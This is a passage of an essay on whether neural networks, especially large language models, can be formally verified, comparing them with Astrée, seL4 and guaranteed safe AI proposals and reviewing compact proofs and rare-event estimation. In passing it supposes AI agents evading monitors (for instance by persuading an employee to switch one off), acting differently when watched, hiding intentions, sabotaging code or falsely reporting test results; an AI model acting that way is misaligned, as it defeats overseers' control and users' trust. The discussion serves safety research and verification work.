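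The analysis may also require a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues note that verifying robustness is NP-complete even for simple networks whose only nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but every known method of deciding whether one exists takes exponential time in the worst case. If every robust network had a short, easily checked proof of its robustness, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. So there are probably robust networks with no short proof in any abstract domain.

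Tegmark and Omohundro's argument from Gödel's completeness theorem has the same weakness. They reason that because real computers have finitely many states, any safety property that has no proof can be violated. This is true, but the shortest proof might require checking every case, which is infeasible even for a small colour image. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence that a system is unsafe.

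None of this rules out success, since the worst cases didn't stop Astrée either. But the existence theorem applies equally to networks that nobody will ever manage to verify, so it barely helps predict whether verification will succeed. Blanchet and colleagues described the challenge as making the theoretical result practical, which they achieved through specialisation.

### Specialised domains for networks

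Researchers have already begun to specialise static analysis for neural networks. According to Singh and colleagues, octagons and other classical domains suit networks badly, because networks have many nonlinear steps and usually no loops. Urban (2024), in *Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines*, dates the first use of abstract interpretation on networks to AI2, a 2018 system. By 2022, researchers had designed several new domains, including some that compute bounds for groups of neurons jointly.

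One of these, DeepPoly, shows how a new domain can remove a false alarm. The usual nonlinear step in a network is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If x lies in [a, b], with a below zero and b above it, the graph of ReLU has a bend at zero. DeepPoly encloses this bent graph between two straight lines. The upper line gives

ReLU(x) ≤ b(x − a) / (b − a),

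and the lower one is either 0 or x, whichever encloses the smaller area.

Here is a simplified version of Urban's example. The inputs u and v each lie in [0, 1], and the network computes

q = u + v − 1
r = ReLU(q)
y = 1.5u + 1.5v + 2 − 2r

The task is to prove that y is always greater than r. Since q lies in [−1, 1], r lies in [0, 1]. An analysis that remembers only this range for r has to allow for u = v = 0 and r = 1 together, which would make y zero, so it raises an alarm. DeepPoly also remembers that r ≤ 0.5q + 0.5, which is the same as r ≤ 0.5u + 0.5v. Substituting this into the formula for y gives

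y ≥ 1.5u + 1.5v + 2 − (u + v) = 0.5u + 0.5v + 2 ≥ 2.

As r never exceeds 1, the property holds.

This looks a lot like the work on Astrée, where designers traced an alarm to a missing relationship and built a domain to express it. The DeepPoly rule works for any ReLU in any network because it needs only the two bounds a and b. Singh and colleagues report that domains designed for networks can analyze networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers, though the results may not be precise.

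### Are networks really more uniform?

Neural networks are in one sense clearly simpler to analyse than ordinary programs. Urban writes out a small network as a Python program, and apart from reading the inputs and choosing the final answer, it has only two kinds of statement: weighted sums and ReLUs. It has no pointers or interrupts to model, and because it has no loops, the analyser doesn't need widening. A better way to handle ReLU applies throughout the network.

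But Airbus's code repeated whole components as well as individual statements, and engineers had designed those components to behave well. The ellipse domain worked because a stable filter satisfies a simple condition on its constants, and the designers could recognise filters in the code. Singh and colleagues point out that individual neurons, unlike program variables, have no meaning of their own. Someone tracing an alarm backwards through a network may find only more weighted sums.

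Tegmark and Omohundro are more hopeful about this. They cite interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of networks, as evidence that language models share recurring circuits. If such circuits turn out to be common and have simple mathematical descriptions, a verifier could exploit them as Astrée exploited filters. Whether they are common and simple to describe seems to be the most important open question for the optimistic reading, and counting kinds of statement doesn't answer it.

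Cordeiro and colleagues explain that many network verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, while hardware rounds every result. The rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between machines and even between runs, so the same network can give different outputs for the same input. Researchers have found inputs for which a network violates a property that a verifier had proved using exact arithmetic. Astrée's proofs allow for rounding, and a proof about a deployed model would have to do the same for every order of operations the hardware might use.

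### Who would pay for the tuning

Urban and Miné say that demand for network verification comes mainly from the car and aircraft industries, which want to use networks for tasks such as landing a plane from camera images. These industries have a strong incentive to find cheaper methods, because verification already accounts for more than half the cost of developing avionics software. Dalrymple and colleagues say the cost per system should fall because developers can reuse specifications and verification methods. Astrée's history supports this, as the A340 proof took about two years and the A380 proof took less than one.

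However, this demand is for networks with a fixed job, which can be far smaller than a language model. Airbus also maintains its software for decades, so it has a long time to recover the cost of a proof. AI companies often replace their leading models within a year, so tuning is worthwhile for them only if most of it carries over to the next model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI offers a way around some of these difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a system with three parts besides the AI itself. A world model predicts how the AI's outputs could affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. They grade each part by how much safety it would provide:

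| Part | Level 0 | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification | None | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

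Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, such as an ordinary proof that failure is impossible. On these scales, the A340 proof would probably get a 9 for its verifier but only a 3 for its specification.

The guarantee can apply to each output instead of the network that produced it, so the network can remain a black box. For example, an AI might propose a DNA sequence, and the synthesis machine would make it only if the verifier could show that the risk of harmful use was below a set limit. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that a world model may be much simpler than the AI acting in that world. The rules of chess are far simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and checking that a move is legal requires no knowledge of how the player chose it.

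Such a guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand and 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

Critics doubt that anyone can model open-ended situations this well. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI could carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably only if sufficiently accurate models of the world were possible. That is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but people must also be able to check them. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a model of human behaviour may not be both highly accurate and interpretable, and suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviours instead.

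Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful verified systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they call "far too messy". They think networks are valuable because they learn well, and that AI could later rewrite what a network has learned as ordinary code with a proof attached. People wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the code, because a small program can check the proof. One such checker has only 300 lines of Python. Rewriting the network's knowledge as code is the hard part. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, but they acknowledge that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence to turn all of its own knowledge into code.

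Either approach could make AI much safer without anyone proving a property of a billion-parameter language model. That would be a success for formal methods, but it would not show that networks themselves had come to be verified the way flight software was.

### What must be true of networks

For that to happen by the route Astrée took, several things would have to be true:

- Lost precision in large networks has a small number of common causes, so that each new domain turns many "unknown" results into proofs.
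- The properties hold for reasons that a manageable domain can express. A model that behaves well because of millions of unrelated numerical coincidences may have no proof of practical length.
- The computing time needed for a precise analysis grows only moderately with the size of the model, as it did for Airbus's programs.
- Most of a specialised verifier still works when a developer trains a new model with a similar architecture and method.
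- The proofs cover the rounded arithmetic of the hardware that runs the model.
- People can state the desired property for a broad set of inputs. Singh and colleagues say this is difficult for images and text, because the individual numbers that a network receives have no clear meaning.

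## The case that guarantees will stay narrow

Very little ordinary software has met conditions like these. Astrée proved one class of property for one family of programs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, worked for twelve years mainly on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving software correct. He describes a few "islands of success" in a field that otherwise had very little practical impact. Sceptics therefore expect much the same for networks, with proofs of simple properties in a few favourable cases and testing everywhere else.

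### Islands of success

The richest proofs about software have taken the most labour. The proof that the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of C match their specification is about 165,000 lines long, and people wrote it in a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of an argument. At the same rate of about 19 lines of proof per line of code, the A340 program would have needed about 2.5 million lines of proof. CompCert, a compiler, has about 6,000 lines of code and 32,000 lines of correctness proof. Donaldson also cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement, so a statement twice as long would need about four times as much proof.

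Other successes needed less labour because their designers chose more modest goals. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks whether Windows device drivers follow the operating system's rules, which is again one kind of property in one kind of program.

Donaldson's own tool, GPUVerify, is perhaps the closest parallel to Astrée. It looks for data races in GPU kernels, which are functions that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor. A race always involves exactly two threads, so the tool checks an arbitrary pair and assumes the others may have written anything to shared memory. This approximation was precise enough for most kernels in the public benchmark suites.

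But suppose each thread writes to a position it looks up in a shared table, which other threads have filled with distinct numbers. No two threads can write to the same position, but GPUVerify has to allow for equal entries, so it raises a false alarm. Donaldson's team designed a richer abstraction for some of these cases, but users had to write the necessary invariants by hand. Running times were also erratic, and simplifying a program sometimes made it much slower to verify. Donaldson credits the tool's success to an abstraction that suited its domain rather than to a general advance in verification. If he is right, success with one family of programs does little to make the next family easier to verify.

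Companies that wanted to analyse millions of lines of ordinary code mostly gave up soundness. Coverity, a commercial analyser, and Infer, which Facebook developed, report likely bugs and may miss others, so a clean result from either is useful but doesn't prove that the code is free of bugs.

### What automatic verifiers can do in 2026

The best current measure of automatic verifiers for ordinary programs is SV-COMP, an annual competition. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives results for 36,402 problems about C programs. A tool solves a problem by proving the property or finding a real violation within 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the top-scoring tool in each category.

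| Category | Problems | Solved by the winner | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 4,145 | 3,834 (92%) | 0 | 2 |
| Termination | 2,146 | 1,780 (83%) | 1 | 0 |
| Integer overflow | 8,218 | 6,700 (82%) | 0 | 0 |
| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | 2,513 (80%) | 1 | 3 |
| Reachability | 14,375 | 8,053 (56%) | 2 | 0 |
| Real software systems | 4,394 | 1,920 (44%) | 0 | 0 |

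The tools do well on memory safety, termination and overflow, which mean the same thing in every program. They do worse on reachability, which is whether a program can ever call a particular function. Programmers can express almost any requirement this way by having the program call that function whenever the requirement fails. The tools do worst on real software, although the winner in that category, Mopsa, uses abstract interpretation and gave no wrong answers.

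These figures probably understate what a dedicated team could do. The competition doesn't allow entrants to spend a year adapting a tool to one program, as Astrée's developers did for the A340. The contributors also choose the problems, so 44% isn't an estimate for software in general. Still, this was the competition's fifteenth edition, and the generic tools remain far from routine proofs about real systems.

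The results also show what can happen when an analyser gives up soundness. The competition deducts 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof, and Infer scored −131,447 on reachability, a loss of about nine points per problem. Infer's developers built it to find bugs during development and didn't enter it in the competition, so the score is a poor guide to its usefulness, but it does show that a popular analyser can be nearly worthless as a source of proofs.

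### Four problems of scale

Donaldson attributes the thin record to four separate problems, which he describes as they stood before AI became good at writing proofs.

Proof scale is the amount of argument that people must write down, including repairs to existing proofs. Adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year of re-verification. Progress is also hard to judge, because a seemingly minor lemma may need extra machinery that must then be carried through every theorem that depends on it.

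The number of states a system can have limits the automatic tools. Ten components with ten states each have 10 billion combined states, and every further component multiplies the total by ten. Researchers have found ways to skip many of these states, but the savings depend on the system's structure. If ten identical components all communicate with one another, symmetry can cut the work by a factor of up to 10!, about 3.6 million. If they are connected in a ring, the factor is only about 10, and without symmetry there is no saving. There is little reason to expect training to produce exact symmetries among a network's neurons, so this shortcut probably won't help much.

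Many tools also use general-purpose solvers to check logical formulas, and these solvers can be fragile. Renaming a variable can make a working proof fail. Engineers at Amazon Web Services reported that this fragility worsened as the code of their verified authorisation engine grew, until it delayed deployments.

Static analysis tools have to handle real code, which is messier than a textbook language. Coverity's developers had to support many dialects of C and fit their tool into each customer's build process before they could analyse anything. Networks are easier to handle in this respect because they consist of a few standard operations, although rounding on real hardware complicates verification.

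Team scale is the difficulty of finding people with the right skills and dividing the work among them. A small change to the code can require a large change to the proof, which is a problem for teams that make small, frequent releases. The seL4 team divided the work, but only by designing the proof's structure for that purpose.

### The objection from 1979

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) is the best-known attack on program verification, and it is much older than any of these tools. It criticized what it called the scaling-up argument. Its supporters reasoned that verification could already handle small algorithms and would gradually handle harder ones. Since large systems consist of small algorithms, they thought, the proof of a large system would be the sum of many small proofs.

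De Millo and colleagues accepted that verification would reach harder algorithms, but argued that this didn't show it would scale to large systems, because large systems are not made of such algorithms. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in production systems consists of user interfaces and error messages. Requirements could be just as messy. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates.

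They also argued that programs change too often. Changing one line can break a program, so they saw no reason to think that a proof would still hold after even that small a change. Someone might spend two or three years verifying an important program, then have to start again after the next update.

In a note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport credits the paper with excellent observations but objects to how it framed the debate. In his view, it compared sensible engineering without any verification to an unrealistic kind of verification that only the most naive supporters wanted.

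De Millo and colleagues thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question and predicted that none would ever output "VERIFIED" for a real program. But Astrée produced the equivalent for the A340 in 2003, though only for run-time errors. Their argument about change has held up better for handwritten proofs, as the person-year spent repairing seL4's proofs shows. Engineers can rerun an automatic analyser after a change, which works as long as it is still precise enough on the new version.

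Networks are an extreme case, because retraining can change every parameter at once. A handwritten proof about particular parameters would be useless for the next model. An automatic verifier could analyze each new model from scratch, as long as its precision didn't depend on accidents of one training run. The objection is therefore a strong argument against handwritten proofs, but a weaker one against automatic analysis like Astrée's.

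### Proofs about a model of the world

Even a perfect proof about software doesn't establish what will happen when the software acts. Andrew Dickson raises this objection to guaranteed safe AI and its world models. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Its onboard software was guaranteed to run as designed and not fail because of bugs. Nobody proved that the craft would land safely, or that a transistor wouldn't fail on the way. Dickson concludes that proofs about AI in the physical world will apply only to simplified and uncertain models of that world.

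Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even though it doesn't specify the temperature. This is over-approximation again, applied to the world instead of a program. It also answers Dickson's worry that a proof would need complete data about initial conditions, since the model can allow for a range of them. A monitor can then compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a more cautious system if they diverge.

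The reply works when somebody can justify the range. Ammann cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot. Its designers approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the simulation was good enough to train the robot to beat most people. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody had certified how wrong the approximation could be. The example therefore supports the claim that simple models are useful, but not that they are sound.

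Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe, because predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating an entire body. Ammann proposes a cruder test that compares every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and static analysts would call those rejections false alarms. Ammann concedes that nobody can yet build a full system of this kind.

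In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro defends a much simpler proposal. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would provably make nothing else. This looks achievable, at least for the software, but the board would still have to decide, without a proof, which sequences are safe. The result is close to what sceptics predict, a narrow guarantee that depends on ordinary human judgement.

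Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann answers with a design that pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, trusted one. At each step, a verifier checks whether the trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety if the advanced one ran for two more steps. If it couldn't, the trusted controller takes over at once. Repeated short proofs can therefore protect a system for a long time. But the design needs a safe state to return to. An electrical grid may have one, but an AI agent that has sent out confidential files can't take them back.

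A further objection is that users can't tell whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof covers. Ammann suggests using cryptographic certificates to tie a proof to a particular system, which would require hardware that nobody can secretly alter.

### Does a world model only move the problem?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that world models and specifications move the problem without solving it, because a developer who would have had to show that an AI is safe must now show that the world model is accurate enough and the verification is sound. He would rather people asked directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He isn't opposed to formal methods, and he maintains Hypothesis, a widely used testing library that can also verify some Python programs.

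Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down for people to inspect. Omohundro adds that engineers already work this way. Chip designers, for example, follow rules that give strong guarantees about how a chip will behave, without modelling all the underlying physics.

Moving a problem can be progress if the new problem is easier. Astrée reduced the question of whether a flight program could overflow to whether Airbus had given the right ranges for its sensors, which engineers can check. The equivalent for an AI that talks to people is much less clear. When one commenter asked Ammann for a sound over-approximation of human psychology, another suggested assuming that people are safe from any message below a certain number of bits, but nobody knows what that number is.

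In a reply below Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful sound approximations are feasible "risible". He complained that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing for feasibility but the dangers of advanced AI when arguing for importance. This is a fair criticism of the case as a whole, even if different people make the two arguments. He also wrote that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee, which seems wrong. Astrée's guarantee depends on sensor readings staying within assumed ranges, so it makes sense to have an onboard monitor that detects when they don't.

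Some advocates of formal methods are closer to the sceptics than to the optimists on whether anyone will prove a broad property of a billion-parameter model. Hatfield-Dodds, a sceptic, says that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. Among the advocates, Ammann largely agrees and says that the guarantees in guaranteed safe AI are meant to cover the world model, not large networks. She also considers the approach a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain. Omohundro, another advocate, agrees that existing methods of bounding a network's behaviour are unlikely to be practical for transformers, and proposes a gatekeeper that checks a proof before any output takes effect.

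### Which software do networks resemble?

Astrée is famous because it worked, and nobody seems to keep a list of the analysers that stalled at a few hundred alarms. The known cases therefore almost certainly overstate how often such analysers succeed, though the real numbers are unknown. If teams had tried 50 program families and succeeded with 5, someone who read only about the successes would see a perfect record, when the true rate was 10%. The Astrée group's own later work on concurrent code was less successful and still left about a thousand alarms.

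Astrée's developers could also pick a property and a kind of code that suited analysis. People care about verifying language models because the models are powerful and widely used, and neither quality makes a model easier to analyse.

The record may also be biased the other way, making the problem look harder than it is. Omohundro blames the 1979 paper for setting computer science back by decades. If it discouraged people from trying, the record is thin partly for lack of effort. But he gives no figures, and the four problems of scale would have existed anyway.

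The forecast depends heavily on which kind of software one compares networks with:

| Comparison | Example | What it suggests for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Generated control code | Astrée | Complete proofs of simple properties, for small networks with a fixed job |
| Software designed to be proved | seL4, CompCert | Proofs of rich properties, but only for systems built around the proof |
| Software in general | SV-COMP | Many individual successes, with large gaps on real systems |
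| Large products that change often | Coverity, Infer | Tools that find faults but guarantee nothing |
| Methods that work for unknown reasons | Reverse Cuthill–McKee | Years of use without a proof, until someone finds the reason |

The last example comes from De Millo and colleagues. Reverse Cuthill–McKee is a method for rearranging large systems of equations so that computers can solve them more efficiently. Engineers knew from experience that it was far better than the original Cuthill–McKee method, and they used it for years without knowing why before mathematicians proved that it was better.

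A small network that controls one part of an aircraft resembles the code Astrée was built for, and the optimistic forecast may well be right about it. A general-purpose language model is more like the cases in the last two rows, because its developers replace it often and nobody has written down exactly what it should do or can fully explain why it works. On that comparison, the chance of a proof that meets the four conditions by the end of 2031 is probably a few per cent at most. Developers could change which comparison applies by designing models to be proved correct, as the makers of CompCert did with their compiler. AI that writes proofs with little human effort could also make the whole record a weaker guide, because the record mostly reflects what human experts had time to do.

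### What would settle it

Much of the selection effect would disappear if people who use the networks, rather than people who build verifiers, chose the test networks in advance. Teams would report every attempt, including failures. If the share of broad properties they could prove rose steadily each year, the sceptics' base rate would soon be out of date.

Another useful test would be to tune a verifier on one model, freeze it, and run it on the developer's next model. If most of the proofs still succeeded, the 1979 objection about changed programs would no longer be persuasive for networks. Specialisation would be too slow for an industry that retrains so often if every new model needed a new abstraction.

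Settling the dispute over world models would take a working system. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. To be convincing, the system would have to approve most of the safe actions that an AI proposed, since a checker that rejects everything is sound but useless. Outsiders would also have to try hard, and fail, to find an approved action that caused harm, in a domain that the project's supporters hadn't picked for being easy.

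## The case for proving claims about parts and surrounding software

Optimists and sceptics mostly disagree about whether anyone can verify a whole network. A third reading is that Astrée worked because its developers chose something they could verify. They checked generated control code for run-time errors, and didn't try to handle C programs in general or prove that the aircraft would fly correctly. They didn't need to analyse the sensors, because the proof covered every reading in the ranges that Airbus supplied.

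People could treat a language model the same way, as a source of unknown values, and prove claims about the code that receives those values. They could also verify small pieces of a network, or accept a guarantee weaker than a proof.

### Software around the model

Suppose an AI agent can act only by sending commands to a program that runs them. A developer might want to prove that

for every sequence of commands y, run(y) leaves the monitoring software switched on.

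The proof holds for every possible output y, so it covers whatever the network produces, and nobody has to examine the network's parameters. It also still holds after the network is retrained, which removes most of the 1979 objection about programs that keep changing.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has moved towards this approach. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and originally aimed to apply guaranteed safe AI in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA planned to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning this would need.

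In November 2025 it cancelled that competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities he wanted to fund would soon exist anyway. He thought he would probably choose none of the applicants. The programme would instead expand its tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

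Ammann adds a political reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis she published in May 2026 as the programme's new director. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers that check its outputs, but she now considers timely international agreement less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the planned demonstrations were also based on the assumption, since proved wrong, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

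The cancelled competition was for AI that would use the tools, so none of this is strong evidence that verifying networks is hopeless. But it does show where a well-funded supporter of mathematical guarantees expects results soonest. HACMS, an American military research programme, is also a good precedent. Attackers tried for a long time to break into real systems, including a helicopter with people on board, that were built on verified components such as seL4, and the components held up.

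### Verified inference

Keystone, one of the projects ARIA funds, applies this approach to the software that runs language models. Donaldson and his collaborators want to build an inference server, the program that takes users' prompts and computes a model's replies, and prove it correct with the help of AI.

Most large programs have no precise specification, but this one does. A transformer computes the next token, a word or part of a word, as a mathematical function M of its parameters θ and the preceding tokens x. The server is correct if

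for all θ and x, serve(θ, x) = M(θ, x).

Proving this is hard because a fast server does more than evaluate M. It reuses earlier work when two prompts begin with the same text, and it adds new requests to a batch that is already running. A mistake in this bookkeeping could mix one customer's prompt into another customer's reply. The specification must also account for rounding, which can vary with the batch.

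The formula holds for every θ, including the parameters of a model trained to lie. Keystone's proof would therefore show nothing about a model's goals or how it will behave. If the model's function M produces output that sabotages a user's code, a correct server will produce that same output.

Verified inference could still support the claim that the model answering users computes the same function as the one evaluators tested. Without that, a good test result might not apply to the deployed system. Showing that the function itself is safe would still require separate evidence.

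Containment software could support a stronger claim, such as the one about the monitoring software. The proof would have to cover every route from the agent to the monitor, including routes outside the computer, such as persuading an employee to switch the monitor off. Someone also has to decide which commands are harmful, and Donaldson points out that a proof checker can't catch a mistake in the specification. Ammann similarly expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proof work, so the programme is also funding better ways for people to inspect them.

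Some properties can be proved about ordinary code instead of the model. For example, the coding assistant in section one must never report that a test passed when the log shows a failure. A program could read the log and display the result next to the assistant's message. A proof about that program would guarantee that the displayed result matches the log, though the assistant could still write something false.

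### Short proofs about small transformers

Claims about the network itself require looking inside it. A trained network might be easier to verify if interpretability research can show what algorithm it has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers. Each had one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much weight to give each earlier token. The task was to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63.

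The networks had learned a simple method. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever has the most weight. The researchers used this knowledge to prove lower bounds on accuracy over all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million. They measured the length of a proof by the arithmetic needed to compute it. These are averages over the 151 networks:

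| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Also take worst cases over groups of those inputs | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second method works because the attention head averages the contributions of the input numbers. If the network is right on the relevant inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. The method cut the arithmetic by a factor of about 4 million and lost less than five percentage points. A further 16-fold reduction lost 25 points.

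The trick in the last two rows doubled the guaranteed accuracy by reducing the kind of precision loss seen in interval analysis. Suppose y lies in [0, 10], z lies in [−1, 1], and we want the minimum of f + g, where f = y and g = −y + z. The sum is z, so its minimum is −1. Minimising the two parts separately gives 0 − 11 = −11, because it sets y to 0 in one part and 10 in the other. The trick first moves the average of g over z, which is −y, into the first part. The parts become 0 and z, and their minimums add up to −1, the true minimum.

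Gross and colleagues ran into a more serious problem when they tried to shorten the proofs further. The attention calculation multiplies several matrices, each of which is close to a much simpler one. But simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst possible way gives a bound on the total error that is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, the problem would get worse in deep networks.

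The main follow-up used a different task but did not remove this obstacle. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are only 120 × 120 = 14,400 inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of how such networks work, but neither was complete enough to give a useful bound.

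That result suggests that compact proofs are already good at exposing incomplete explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them mainly as a way to grade explanations. They are much further from providing guarantees for large models. In principle, they could support a claim such as "this model refuses at least 99.9% of the dangerous requests in this distribution", but researchers still lack a sufficiently accurate explanation of a large model and a way to stop the errors from compounding. Even with such a proof, the worst failures might all be in the remaining 0.1%.

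### Building a circuit that can be verified

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, worked with a much larger model, about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Somani first replaced several of the model's operations that solvers handle badly, then looked for circuits that do particular tasks. A circuit is a subset of the network's connections that still does the task when the others are set to zero. One task was to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation, and another was to choose the right closing bracket.

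An early circuit for brackets made no mistakes on the 256 prompts used to select it, but got only 247 of 256 new prompts right. The next circuit, selected using more prompts, got 255 of 256 right. A third got all 512 new prompts right, but it used all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it was not a small part of the network. The corresponding quotation-mark circuit missed one prompt in 512.

Somani then changed the model again to make a proof possible, swapping the two attention heads in a quotation-mark circuit for short programs that select tokens by their identity and position. Further training adjusted only the parameters that carry the programs' results into the rest of the network. The final circuit needed only one of the programs and had three connections. In 67 seconds, a verifier proved four things about it on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

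- It always prefers the correct quotation mark to the other one.
- Changes to irrelevant parts of the text don't affect its choice.
- Each connection is necessary for at least some prompts.
- The choice survives any small change to the circuit's final internal values.

The last of these follows from a short calculation. Let r be the list of final values, and let the scores of the correct and incorrect marks be u·r + b and v·r + c. If every entry of r changes by at most ε, the correct mark's lead shrinks by at most

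ε × (|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + …).

The choice therefore stays the same as long as the lead is larger than this amount. Dividing the lead by the sum in brackets gives the exact safe distance, which was at least 0.015 for every prompt.

Gross and colleagues accepted looser bounds to get shorter proofs, while Somani proved exact results with a narrower scope. Anyone could confirm the 1,280 choices by running the circuit, so Somani's proof mainly adds the guarantee about small internal changes. The proof also applies to a modified model, and Somani found that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

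The most important finding for safety may be that the rest of the network had a second way of doing the task. When Somani disabled the two original attention heads, before replacing them with programs, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. A proof about one circuit therefore doesn't establish what the whole model will do, because another route may produce a different answer.

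The second property on the list has the same form as a claim that matters for alignment, that a model treats a dangerous request the same way whether or not the prompt hints that evaluators are watching. One could pair each request with a version that contains the hint and prove that a refusal circuit gives the same output for both. To prove the claim for the whole model, someone would also have to find or build such a circuit, extend the proof from a list of prompts to a broad set, and show that nothing else in the network can override the circuit's output.

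### Estimates in place of worst cases

Gross and colleagues suggested that dropping the worst-case assumption might be one way to avoid compounding errors. Suppose a calculation adds 100 errors, each either +1 or −1. A sound analysis has to allow for a total of 100. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total has a standard deviation of only 10, and the chance that it exceeds 50 in either direction is less than one in a million.

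The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, wants to make this kind of reasoning systematic. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls it a heuristic argument. According to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), the basic rule is to treat two quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they aren't. New arguments can therefore overturn an estimate, which can't happen to a correct proof.

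ARC aims to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing. This matters because a failure with a probability of one in a billion would occur about once a day in a service that answers a billion prompts a day. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence by random testing would take about 3 billion tests with no failures.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding a model could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes a few million samples, while observing one directly would take about 10¹⁸.

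However, the three probabilities alone prove only that the risk is at most 10⁻⁶. If the same unusual prompt triggers all three conditions, the true risk could be a trillion times the estimate. An estimator has to find such connections inside the model, especially if training has produced a model that hides its intentions.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods for estimating the probability that a model's top choice for the next token is a particular unlikely one. They tested transformers with one, two and four layers. They used more than 4 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

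Importance sampling was the most accurate method. It draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change. The other approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to rare cases, was less accurate but still better than plain sampling. ARC remains interested in this approach because importance sampling is likely to fail when nobody can find an input that causes the event, which is when an estimate would be most valuable. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) studies the problem in AI agents and aims to measure failures that alignment training has made exceedingly rare.

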